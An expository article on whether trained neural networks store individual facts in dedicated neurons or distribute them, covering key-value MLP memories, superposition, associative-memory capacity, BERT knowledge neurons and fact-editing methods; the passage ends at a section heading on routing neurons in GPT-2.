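# Dedicated and distributed neurons: how trained networks store individual associations

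## What it means to store an association in one neuron or in many

An artificial neural network computes outputs from inputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the outputs are mostly right. The network acquires general skills, such as grammar, and many individual associations, which are learned links from one particular input to one particular output. Examples include the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, the wrong label "truck" on a single training photo that the network has memorised, and the next words of a passage that the network can recite.

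Researchers have long disagreed about where a network stores an association. It might be stored in a few neurons (the small computing units that make up a network) that do little else, or spread across many neurons that each contribute a little to it and also take part in many other associations. The answer matters to anyone who wants to correct or delete one fact in a network, or find out whether the network contains it.

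### One fact on its way through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of near-identical blocks. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) write the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital as a triple (Ireland, capital, Dublin). They test it by giving BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks, the prompt "The capital of Ireland is __".

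The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the version of BERT that Dai and colleagues used. The vectors then pass through 12 blocks, each with two parts. The attention part copies information between positions, for instance from the vector at "Ireland" to the vector at the blank. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that came in, so the vector at the blank accumulates contributions from each block. At the end, the model compares that vector with one vector for every token in its vocabulary and turns the match scores into probabilities, the highest of which should be for "Dublin".

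Attention can combine "capital" and "Ireland" at the blank, but "Dublin" is not in the prompt, so it has to come from the weights. Most work on the question has focused on the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights.

### The MLP layer as a memory

An MLP layer computes a weighted sum. Leaving out constant terms, for an incoming vector x,

output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ).

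Each neuron i has its own key vector kᵢ and value vector vᵢ. The key detects a pattern, because the product x · kᵢ is large when the incoming vector x resembles the key. A simple non-linear function f, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns this product into the neuron's activation aᵢ. The activation sets how much of vᵢ the neuron adds to the output.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that this is almost the formula of a key-value memory, a lookup table in which a query retrieves the values whose keys it matches. The only difference is that a key-value memory scales its activations to sum to one. Others had already noticed the resemblance, but Geva and colleagues also examined what the keys and values of a trained model contain. They sampled 160 neurons from a model with 16 layers of 4,096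 neurons each. For each sampled neuron, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers they were more often topics, such as television shows.

To interpret a value vector, the team ranked all vocabulary tokens by how strongly the vector promotes them. In the upper layers, for up to 3.5% of neurons, the top token matched the word that followed the text that most strongly activated the neuron. Guessing would produce a match for 0.0004%. In the lower layers, the match rate was close to zero, possibly because those layers produce output in a form that only later layers can use.

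*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer in these terms. Geva and colleagues' measurements are evidence against a general rule that each association has its own neuron, such as one whose key matches "capital of Ireland" and whose value promotes "Dublin". Their students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and the true number is probably higher because they saw only the inputs that activated each neuron most strongly. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. The exceptions tended to involve very common words and very short inputs, so a single neuron may be enough for some frequent patterns.

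### Four facts in a toy layer

An association has dedicated storage when it depends on one or a few neurons that serve little else, and distributed storage when it depends on many neurons that each also serve many other associations. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, drew the same contrast for how networks represent things, and called the dedicated case "local". Dedicated and distributed storage are the ends of a scale, and a real network can fall anywhere between them.

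A layer with four neurons and four facts is small enough to check by hand. The input has one slot per country, so Ireland is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the output has one slot per capital. To keep the arithmetic short the toy leaves out the function f, which allows negative activations. (With ReLU, each distributed neuron would need a twin for its negative half.)

| Neuron | Ireland | France | Japan | Peru | Value vector (Dublin, Paris, Tokyo, Lima) |
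|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Dedicated 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Dedicated 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Dedicated 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Distributed 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (−¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |
| Distributed 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | (¼, −¼, ¼, ¼) |
| Distributed 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | (¼, ¼, −¼, ¼) |
| Distributed 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | (¼, ¼, ¼, −¼) |

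The country columns give each neuron's activation. In the dedicated layer, Ireland activates only neuron 1, so the output is that neuron's value vector, (1, 0, 0, 0), which represents Dublin. In the distributed layer, all four neurons respond to Ireland. Their weighted values add up to ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 1 in the Dublin slot and cancel to zero in the other three. The two layers give the same output for every possible input, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

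Removing neurons does reveal a difference between the two layers. Without neuron 1, the dedicated layer outputs (0, 0, 0, 0) for Ireland, while the other three facts are unaffected. Without neuron 1, the distributed layer outputs (¾, ¼, ¼, ¼) for Ireland, so Dublin still has the highest score. For each of the other three facts, the correct capital's score also drops to ¾. Removing neuron 2 as well changes the distributed layer's output for Ireland to (½, ½, 0, 0), a tie between Dublin and Paris.

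Setting the Dublin entry of all four value vectors to zero deletes the Irish fact from the distributed layer without harming any other fact. This changes every neuron, but while Ireland now yields nothing, France, Japan and Peru work exactly as before.

### Neurons and directions

The Irish fact can be deleted cleanly because it occupies a single direction, even though it involves every neuron. If the four activations are treated as coordinates in a four-dimensional space, Ireland produces the point (−1, 1, 1, 1), and the other countries produce points at right angles to it. Multiplying the activations by (−¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and adding them up gives 1 for Ireland and 0 for the other three, so this combination of neurons is selective for Ireland even though no single neuron in the layer is.

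Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls a rotated local code the trivial kind of distribution. He distinguishes it from two other kinds, composition and superposition, using coloured shapes as an example. In composition, a network might have some neurons for colours and others for shapes, and represent a green square by activating one of each. In superposition, it might instead give each coloured shape an arbitrary pattern over a few shared neurons, so that individual neurons mean little on their own but four together are enough to tell sixteen shapes apart.

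Superposition means representing more features than there are neurons, where a feature is a direction that stands for something. A four-dimensional space has room for only four directions at right angles, so a fifth country in the toy example would have to overlap with the others. Recalling one fact would then partly activate the others, an error known as cross-talk. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe two opposing pressures. The function f acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with the neuron axes, while a shortage of neurons pushes features off those axes. Overlap causes less error when features are rarely active together, so the number of facts a layer can hold depends largely on how often they are.

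Researchers may be able to read a feature from a direction that the network does not use, so directions need the same causal tests as neurons. Olah gives the example of a network with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A weighted sum of the neurons for red shapes detects red, even though the network has no separate feature for red.

### Selective, necessary, sufficient, and where the fact is stored

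Suppose a neuron seems dedicated to the Irish fact. Papers in this field often treat four claims about such a neuron as one, but each needs its own experiment.

To test whether a neuron is selective, meaning active for this association and little else, researchers record its activation on many inputs. Dai and colleagues used a score for each neuron's contribution to the answer to trace the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital to two neurons in BERT. They then ran web sentences through the model with the word "Dublin" blanked out. The neurons' average activation was 5.77 on a sentence stating that Dublin is Ireland's capital and largest city, and 1.27 on one calling it perhaps the country's most iconic destination. Both sentences name Ireland, so the neurons appear to respond to the relation and not just the country. But these recordings show only a correlation between the neurons' activity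 and the fact, and only on the inputs tested.

To test whether a neuron is necessary for recalling a fact, researchers ablate it, meaning they switch it off and see whether recall fails. When Dai and colleagues set the neurons associated with a fact to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average, so the neurons contribute to recall, but most of the probability remains without them. A weak effect like this is hard to interpret because the network may store a second copy of the association elsewhere. A strong effect can also mislead if the neuron supports recall in general, so careful researchers also test unrelated facts.

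To test sufficiency, the experimenter increases the neuron's activation. Doubling the activations raised the probability of the correct answer by 31% on average, but this is fairly weak evidence because the prompt had already named the country. A stricter test removes the name from the prompt and activates the neuron directly. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to neurons for single people and places in the language model Qwen2.5-7B.

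A neuron could pass all three tests and still not store the fact. Suppose a neuron in an early layer responds to any mention of Ireland and writes a marker meaning "this is Ireland". Later layers, using thousands of shared neurons, turn the marker plus "capital" into "Dublin", and the marker plus "currency" into "euro". Silencing the early neuron would remove everything the model can recall about Ireland, and activating it without the name would bring everything back. Yet the link to Dublin is in the later layers, and the early neuron is only an access point. Yona and colleagues interpret their own neurons in roughly this way. Examining what the neuron writes helps distinguish storage from access. If its value vector promotes "Dublin" directly, at least part of the link is in the neuron. If it writes something that becomes "Dublin" only after further processing, the later weights matter as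 well. Testing whether the capital can be changed without changing the currency is also useful, but it isn't decisive, because a strong enough push at an access point might override a fact stored elsewhere.

Researchers also disagree about what these neurons store. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the attribution method of Dai and colleagues to grammar. The method picked out one BERT neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", much as it picks out neurons for capitals. They argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge; the word "association" can refer to either.

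### Grandmother cells and the case for distributed representations

Neuroscientists had a version of this argument first. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, recounts that Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969 about a fictional surgeon who removed the brain cells that encoded a patient's mother. The patient still understood what a mother was but had lost all associations with his own, and the surgeon moved on to "grandmother cells". Lettvin's joke gave its name to the hypothesis that single cells stand for single complex things. Barwich argues that neuroscience mostly forgot the idea without disproving it, partly because nobody had specified what such a cell would respond to. According to the review *Grandmother cells and localist representations*, the vast majority of neuroscientists reject it out of hand, even though highly selective units turn up in both brains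 and artificial networks. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports recordings from surgical patients in which 314 neurons responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and 86 of those also responded to the written name. Some of these neurons might have responded to other pictures if more had been shown. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, show a cell that fired for the actor Mr. T and also for Dolph Lundgren, who appeared in another film of the same series. They regard such cells as pointers, which again give access to details that the brain stores elsewhere.

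Hinton and colleagues made the classic case for distributed storage in artificial networks. They wrote that if each connection helps to store many patterns, it is "impossible to point to a particular place" where one memory is stored. They saw practical advantages in this. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will automatically generalize this to gorillas, because the two have similar patterns, and the network can add a new concept without a spare unit. When facts are unrelated, the same spillover is harmful, and they called it interference. Capital cities are close to this case, since knowing Ireland's capital does little to help predict Peru's.

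Hinton and colleagues trained a network on 20 words paired with randomly chosen meanings. It had 20 middle units, enough for one per word, but training produced a distributed solution in which each unit served many words. The trained network was right 99.9% of the time. Removing any one middle unit typically caused slightly more errors on several words, rather than the loss of a single word. In 10,000 trials with a unit missing, there were 140 errors, 83 of which gave the exact meaning of another word. The researchers then added noise to the middle units' connections, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and retrained the network with a few words left out. Accuracy on the omitted words also improved substantially. A network with a separate unit for each word would not have recovered them, so the researchers proposed this spontaneous recovery as a signature of distributed storage.

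## How many facts a layer can hold under each scheme

It is hard to tell how a trained network stores its facts, so researchers compare storage schemes on memories they build by hand. The simplest is the linear associative memory, which Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972. It is a single matrix of weights, with no hidden neurons and no non-linear function f.

### Signal and cross-talk

Every fact i gets a key vector kᵢ, which stands for the question (Ireland, capital), and a value vector vᵢ, which stands for the answer (Dublin). These vectors belong to facts, unlike the keys and values of an MLP layer, which belong to neurons. Multiplying a value by its transposed key gives a matrix, and the memory is the sum of these matrices over all facts:

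W = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ.

To recall fact j, the network multiplies W by kⱼ. If all keys have length one, the result is

W kⱼ = vⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ.

The first term is the signal. The rest is cross-talk, in which every other stored answer appears in proportion to the overlap between its key and kⱼ.

Keys at right angles to each other produce no cross-talk, but a space of d dimensions can contain only d of them, so a linear memory with such keys holds at most d facts, as Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. The memory can hold more facts if some keys overlap. Suppose Ireland, France, Japan and Peru have the keys (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), and we add Kenya with (½, ½, ½, ½), Norway with (½, ½, −½, −½), Cuba with (½, −½, ½, −½) and Nepal with (½, −½, −½, ½). The new keys are at right angles to each other, and each has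 an overlap of ½ or −½ with each of the old ones. If every capital has its own output slot, Ireland's key now yields 1 for Dublin, ½ for each of the four new capitals and 0 for the other three. For all eight countries, the right capital scores 1 and no wrong one scores more than ½, so four dimensions are enough for eight facts.

Random directions overlap less as the number of dimensions grows, and in 1,000 dimensions two of them typically overlap by about 0.03. The contributions of different facts also partly cancel because their signs are random. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate that with random keys and values, cross-talk among n facts in d dimensions adds an error of about √n/d to each candidate answer's score. With 10,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, the error is about 0.1, against a signal of 1.

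But the right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the largest of n random errors is about √(2 ln n) times the typical one. Setting this largest error equal to the signal gives d² = 2n ln n. Barnfield and colleagues prove that this is the exact limit for large memories. With more weights than this, some matrix ranks every right answer first, and with fewer, no matrix does. The plain sum W needs four times as many weights, about 8n ln n. By these formulas, a matrix of a million weights (d = 1,000) holds about 13,000 facts as a plain sum and about 46,500 at best, compared with 1,000 for keys at right angles. The formulas are only approximate at this size. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) reports that trained matrices held somewhat more facts than the limit predicts.

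Well below the best possible capacity, the plain sum already fails on a few facts that happen to suffer unusually bad cross-talk, though it still answers most queries correctly. Barnfield and colleagues repair these failures by reserving a small block of coordinates and writing corrections there for the failing facts only, each in proportion to how far the fact fell short. An efficient shared memory can thus include a region that serves only exceptions, although the corrections overlap within it.

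Giorlandino and colleagues found that training their matrices had pushed the right answers' scores just past the highest score a wrong answer was likely to reach. The plain sum spreads the right answers' scores more widely, so some facts get more strength than they need and others too little. The team also studied memories that pass through a middle layer of fewer than d linear units. With a quarter as many units as dimensions, the limit on n ln n drops only from 0.5d² to about 0.31d². For d = 1,000, that would let 250 units carry about 30,000 facts, or 120 facts per unit.

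### Removing one fact from a shared matrix

In the example with eight countries, storing a fact changes only one row of the matrix, because each capital has its own output slot. Keys and values in a language model have non-zero entries almost everywhere, so storing a fact changes nearly all d² weights, and each weight ends up storing a small part of nearly every fact.

Removing a fact is still easy when keys overlap, as it was in the distributed toy layer. Subtracting vⱼkⱼᵀ leaves exactly the matrix that the other facts would have produced on their own. This is a rank-one update, which means the change is a single column multiplied by a single row. After Kenya's term is subtracted, Kenya's key yields 0 for Nairobi, and the outputs for several other countries are slightly cleaner because Nairobi no longer appears in their cross-talk.

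The exact method requires the fact's key and value, and it works only if the memory is a plain sum. An editor who knows Kenya's key but not its value can instead force the output for that key to zero. The smallest change that does this subtracts Kenya's whole output, including its cross-talk, from each country's output in proportion to that country's overlap with Kenya. Ireland's score for Dublin falls from 1 to ¾, while Norway's output does not change because its key is at right angles to Kenya's. ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, also makes rank-one changes, and it has to estimate the key.

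### One neuron per fact, or many facts per neuron

With one neuron per fact, an MLP layer of width m holds at most m facts. Researchers build such memories when they want something simple to analyse. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) gave three neurons to each subject-answer pair so that the layer could fill in a missing answer, relation or subject. With 100 subjects and 100 possible answers, their design takes 30,000 neurons. They remark that a layer with overlapping embeddings would need far fewer.

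Nichani and colleagues prove that an MLP can store a number of facts nearly proportional to its number of weights. In their construction, the neurons' key vectors start out random. Each neuron's value vector is a weighted sum of all the facts' answers, where each answer's weight depends on how the neuron responds to that fact's key. Every neuron therefore helps store every fact. With many neurons, the layer's output resembles that of the linear memory, except that the overlap between two keys is raised to a power. Cubing reduces an overlap of 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves the signal at 1, so the non-linear function f suppresses cross-talk and lets the layer store more facts.

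They also trained linear memories and MLPs by gradient descent, and the number of facts these models could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew as the theory predicts. In another experiment, with 1,024 facts, a one-layer transformer with more attention weights needed fewer MLP weights to reach almost the same accuracy. Some facts may therefore not be stored in the MLP neurons at all.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a construction that stores on the order of P / log P facts in P weights. They also show that the number of facts cannot grow faster than this under any scheme if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, because the network needs a different setting of its weights for each possible set of facts. They criticise earlier work, including work by Dai and colleagues and by Geva and colleagues, for assuming that individual neurons store facts, because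 such storage scales worse than what researchers observe in language models.

A layer with d = 1,000 and m = 4,000 has 2 × 1,000 × 4,000 = 8 million weights. The table compares the two schemes for this layer and for two larger ones.

| d | m | Weights P | Facts at one per neuron | Facts at P / ln P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 8 million | 4,000 | about 500,000 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 32 million | 8,000 | about 1.9 million |
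| 4,000 | 16,000 | 128 million | 16,000 | about 6.9 million |

The last column shows how fast the number of facts grows but leaves out constant factors, which can be large. To store the same facts, Nichani and colleagues' construction needs 10 to 104 times as many weights as the best one by Garcia and colleagues, which needs about 6 to 10 times as many as an MLP trained by gradient descent. Whatever the constants, the distributed scheme holds more facts once d and m are large enough, because each time both double, the dedicated scheme's capacity doubles and the distributed scheme's nearly quadruples.

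Measurements on trained models also favour the distributed scheme. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models of different sizes on random data, which leaves nothing to generalise from, and found that the models stopped memorising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter using synthetic facts, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). Picking one answer out of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so storing 4,000 facts in dedicated neurons with 8 million weights uses less than 0.01 bits per weight.

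This comparison is somewhat biased against dedicated neurons. The measured figures cover whole networks, including attention. A single neuron could also store several facts about one country, because its value vector has 1,000 entries and later layers might read both the capital and the currency from it. The capacity argument is therefore weaker against one neuron per country than against one neuron per fact, although the layer could still store facts about at most 4,000 countries this way.

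A Hebbian memory is a sum of key-value products like W. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, any MLP is equivalent to such a sum after a suitable transformation of its keys. A layer with one neuron per fact can also meet this condition, so the equivalence does not show which of the two schemes a trained network uses.

### The decoding margin

The discussion so far assumes that the memory receives exactly the key under which it stored the fact. In a transformer, attention assembles the query from the words of the prompt and mixes in some irrelevant ones. The memory therefore has to tolerate some error in the query. Garcia and colleagues measure this tolerance by the decoding margin, which is the right answer's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

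The more facts a memory holds, the less noise it tolerates in a query. Suppose attention delivers (0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) instead of Ireland's key (1, 0, 0, 0). With only the original four countries in memory, Dublin scores 0.7 and the other capitals 0.3, so the answer is still right. With all eight, Nairobi scores 0.8, so the memory returns Nairobi instead of Dublin. Adding four facts cuts the margin for a clean query from 1 to ½, which is too small for this much noise.

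Garcia and colleagues tested the effect by putting trained MLPs that stored 2,048 facts into a small transformer. Once the MLP was wide enough to answer every clean query correctly, the transformer still made mistakes until further widening increased the margin. The noise from attention also increased with the number of irrelevant tokens in the prompt. The thin margins that Giorlandino and colleagues found near the capacity limit would therefore be risky in a transformer. Garcia and colleagues prove that, for bounded noise, the number of facts a transformer block can store still grows as P / log P, so the need for a margin reduces capacity by a constant factor without changing its growth rate.

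### Editing facts by replacing the whole MLP

If an MLP can work as a self-contained store of facts, one way to edit them is to replace it with a new MLP built from the corrected list. Garcia and colleagues call this MLP swapping. They trained a one-layer transformer on 16,384 facts about books and their authors, each phrased 16 ways, and stored the facts in an MLP with 512 hidden neurons. That is 32 facts per neuron, too many for a dedicated scheme. The MLP has about 393,000 weights (P), so P / ln P is about 30,500, which is at least the right order of magnitude.

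They then assigned new authors to 10% of the books and compared swapping with three existing editors: ROME, its extension MEMIT, which makes many edits at once, and AlphaEdit, which is designed to keep its changes away from the keys of facts that should stay the same. The overall score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the changed facts, on new phrasings of them, and on the facts that should stay the same. The table omits accuracy on new phrasings because it is nearly identical to accuracy on the changed facts.

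| Method | Changed facts | Unchanged facts | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swapping | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.482 | 0.766 | 0.550 |
| MEMIT | 0.004 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| ROME | 0.834 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

ROME and MEMIT had similar overall scores, but ROME wrote most of the new facts and destroyed nearly all the others, whereas MEMIT left the old facts intact and wrote almost none of the new ones. Some editors did better with smaller batches. When only 2% of the facts changed, AlphaEdit scored 0.924 and MEMIT 0.729, but ROME scored only 0.026.

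Swapping has a large advantage in this test because it rebuilds the store from a complete list of the facts, which nobody has for an ordinary language model. The researchers also designed the transformer so that its facts would sit in one replaceable MLP, with a small separate component for the wording of sentences. In a second version, with a hand-constructed MLP of 1,024 neurons, the best of the older editors reached 0.847 at 10%, while swapping stayed above 0.98. The older editors' failures may therefore depend partly on how the MLP stores its facts and how much spare capacity it has. The experiment shows that someone can replace a distributed store cleanly without working out what each neuron does, but it provides little evidence about how to change one fact in a model whose other facts are unknown.

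### Which facts get room of their own

Capacity results show which schemes are efficient, but training may not find the most efficient one. It may also pay to treat some facts differently from others. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analyse this with a measure of how much of a dimension each feature gets to itself. Applied to the keys above, it is

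Cᵢ = (kᵢ · kᵢ)² / Σⱼ (kᵢ · kⱼ)²,

where the sum includes fact i. With four countries at right angles, each has C = 1. With eight, each has C = 1 / (1 + 4 × ¼) = ½, and the total is still four, the number of dimensions.

Scherlis and colleagues calculated how a simple network should divide this total when some features affect its errors more than others. The best allocation gives the most important features a full dimension each, makes less important ones share, and leaves out the least important. In their example with six features and three neurons, a feature that is 2.5 times as important as each of the others gets a full dimension no matter how rarely the features are active. Sharing helps only when features are active rarely enough. If they are often active together, the best network represents some fully and ignores the rest.

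For facts, frequency should work much like importance, since a fact that comes up often in the training text contributes more to the network's total error. Nichani and colleagues find that when a memory is too small for all its facts, and a few facts are much more common than the rest, storing the most common ones brings the error close to the theoretical minimum. Atypical items, such as a mislabelled photo, might also be stored separately, because the general patterns the network has learned predict them wrongly. A fact with a full dimension to itself can still be spread across several neurons. In the distributed toy layer, Ireland's dimension ran through all four. The measure C doesn't detect this spread, because it stays the same if all the keys rotate together.

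The amount of training data also matters. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues consider a language model that recites memorised text. They call using one neuron to detect each passage "extremely inefficient" and expect superposition to suit the task, because two passages never occur at the same moment and so cannot interfere. They studied the effect of training in a much simpler network, which has to compress 10,000 input features, each zero 99.9% of the time, into two hidden units and then reconstruct the input.

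With few training examples, the network memorised the examples themselves and spaced them evenly around a circle in the plane of its two units. With many, it instead represented five of the 10,000 features, arranged as a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. At intermediate numbers of examples, its error on new data rose before it fell, a pattern called double descent. Adam Jermyn replicated the work and saw the same stages, but the switch to general features came at about 20,000 examples rather than 5,000. In his tests, networks switched once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data.

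Jermyn also repeated a single example within a set of 30,000. Two or three copies made no difference, but with five copies, the model represented the example in place of one of the five general features. The example then had its own direction but no dedicated neuron, since it shared the two hidden units with the four remaining features. Henighan and colleagues call their investigation very preliminary and leave open whether real models behave the same way.

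## Knowledge neurons in BERT and the dispute over them

The best-known evidence that a trained model stores each fact in a few neurons comes from BERT. Dai and colleagues traced each fact to about four "knowledge neurons" among the model's 36,864 MLP neurons. Other researchers have repeated the search on grammar and on newer language models, and they disagree about how to interpret the results.

### Scoring each neuron

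Dai and colleagues start with a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and record the probability that BERT gives to "Dublin". They then score every MLP neuron at the position of the blank for its contribution to that probability. Let āᵢ be the neuron's normal activation on this prompt, and P(a) the probability of the right answer when the researchers hold the neuron at activation a. The score is

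score(i) = āᵢ ∫₀¹ P′(α āᵢ) dα,

where P′ is the gradient, the rate at which the probability rises with the activation. As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron goes from silent to its normal activation. This is a form of integrated gradients, a general technique for dividing up the credit for a network's output. It averages over the whole path because the gradient at the end can mislead. If the probability has already levelled off there, the gradient is close to zero even for a neuron that made a large difference along the way.

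The researchers approximate the integral in 20 steps. They measure the gradient at 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the neuron's normal activation, average the 20 values and multiply the result by āᵢ. If a neuron's normal activation is 4 and the average gradient is 0.05, its score is 0.2, meaning that raising its activation from zero to normal increases the probability of "Dublin" by 20 percentage points.

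Taken literally, a neuron's score is the drop in probability from silencing that neuron alone. But scoring every neuron separately would take more than six million gradient calculations for a fact with nine prompts, and Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact, so they presumably scaled many neurons together. In that case, each score is a share of a joint effect, and silencing a high-scoring neuron on its own may lower the probability by less than its score suggests, or even raise it. Ablation is therefore needed to confirm the candidates that the scores identify.

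### Why the count comes out at about four

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score. Some of these neurons help with grammar or wording rather than the fact. To remove them, the researchers phrase each fact in almost nine ways on average and keep only the neurons that pass the threshold in a large enough share of the prompts. The required share starts at 70%, and they raise or lower it in steps of five percentage points, separately for each relation, until the average fact has between two and five neurons.

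The search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, across 27,738 facts and 34 relations. The tuning stops only when the number of neurons is between two and five, so the small count is partly a product of the procedure. When Niu and colleagues reran the search, the initial 70% setting left an average of 0.2 neurons for one relation and 10.5 for another.

The filter discards neurons that matter for only one phrasing, but another weakness is that it keeps any neuron that contributes to every prompt, including prompts about other facts. To check for this, Dai and colleagues counted how many neurons pairs of facts shared. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Attribution was more selective than a simpler search that ranked neurons by activation alone. That search found about as many neurons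 per fact, but the average overlaps were 2.85 for the same relation and 1.92 for different relations.

Even so, an overlap of 1.23 out of 4.13 means that each of a fact's neurons is, on average, also a knowledge neuron for about 30% of the other facts with the same relation, or some 240 of roughly 800. The facts could not all have exclusive neurons, because 27,738 facts with 4.13 neurons each would need about 115,000, three times as many as BERT has. Many knowledge neurons are probably selective for a relation or a kind of answer, and only their combination is specific to one fact.

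Another test of selectivity used web text. On sentences that name both the subject and the answer of a fact, with the answer blanked out, the fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485. On sentences that name only the subject, with a random word blanked out, the average was 0.019. The right word for the blank also differs between the two groups, so a neuron that becomes active whenever BERT is about to produce "Dublin", for whatever reason, would pass this test too.

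### Silencing and rewriting facts in BERT

Silencing the knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the answer by 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Silencing the neurons that the simpler search had picked lowered it by only 1.5%, and doubling those lowered it by 1.3%. Attribution therefore finds neurons that substantially affect the answer. But a 29% fall rarely changes which answer comes first, so the neurons are not necessary for recalling most facts. For example, if "Dublin" has a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.1, "Dublin" still leads at 0.43.

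Dai and colleagues also tried to replace ten facts for each relation. They first excluded neurons shared by at least 10% of the relation's facts. They then edited the value vector of each remaining neuron, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The edit changed BERT's answer in 48.5% of cases but produced the intended answer in only 34.4%. The same edit to randomly chosen neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

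This trial comes closest to testing storage, because it changes what the neurons add to the layer's output, but it does not settle the question. A random neuron is likely to be barely active on a given prompt, so rewriting its value vector does little whether or not knowledge neurons store facts. Rewriting other strongly active neurons would have been a fairer comparison. The edit also adds the new answer at eight times its normal strength, so it may override a link that BERT stores elsewhere.

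In another experiment, the researchers tried to erase whole relations that often involve personal information. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons for its facts and set their value vectors to zero. They measured the damage by perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability the model gives to the right word.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change for other relations |
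|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The damage falls mostly on the intended relation, which is good evidence that the neurons are selective for relations. But "erased" is too strong. For citizenship, the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 3.6% to 2.6%. For place of birth it halved, but it was already below 0.1%.

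### Grammatical number in two neurons

Niu and colleagues asked whether the search finds anything specific to facts. They applied it to BERT with 1,000 sentence pairs in which a word such as "this" or "those" has to agree with a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses". It found one neuron for 93% of the word pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that", and another for every pair with "these" or "those". It found neither neuron for pairs of the opposite grammatical number. Both neurons are in the upper layers, where the search also finds most neurons for facts.

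Silencing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and also of words that had not been used to find the neuron, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually goes with a plural noun but can go with a singular one ("scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

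They then checked how often silencing these neurons reverses BERT's choice between the right and the wrong form. It changed at most 5.2% of choices, in a test where accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, they cite Yao and colleagues, who measured how often an edit to knowledge neurons produces the intended answer. The rates ranged from 1.66% with GPT-J to 47.86% with T5-XL, both on the same set of made-up facts. Neither model is BERT, so the range mainly shows how poorly the editing method carries over from one model to another.

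These results concern whether the neurons are necessary for the model's answer, and they agree with Dai and colleagues' finding that the neurons shift probabilities but seldom determine the answer. The grammar experiment also shows that passing the attribution test does not indicate what kind of pattern a neuron responds to. Niu and colleagues were similarly sceptical of the editing method ROME.

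### Routing neurons in GPT-2

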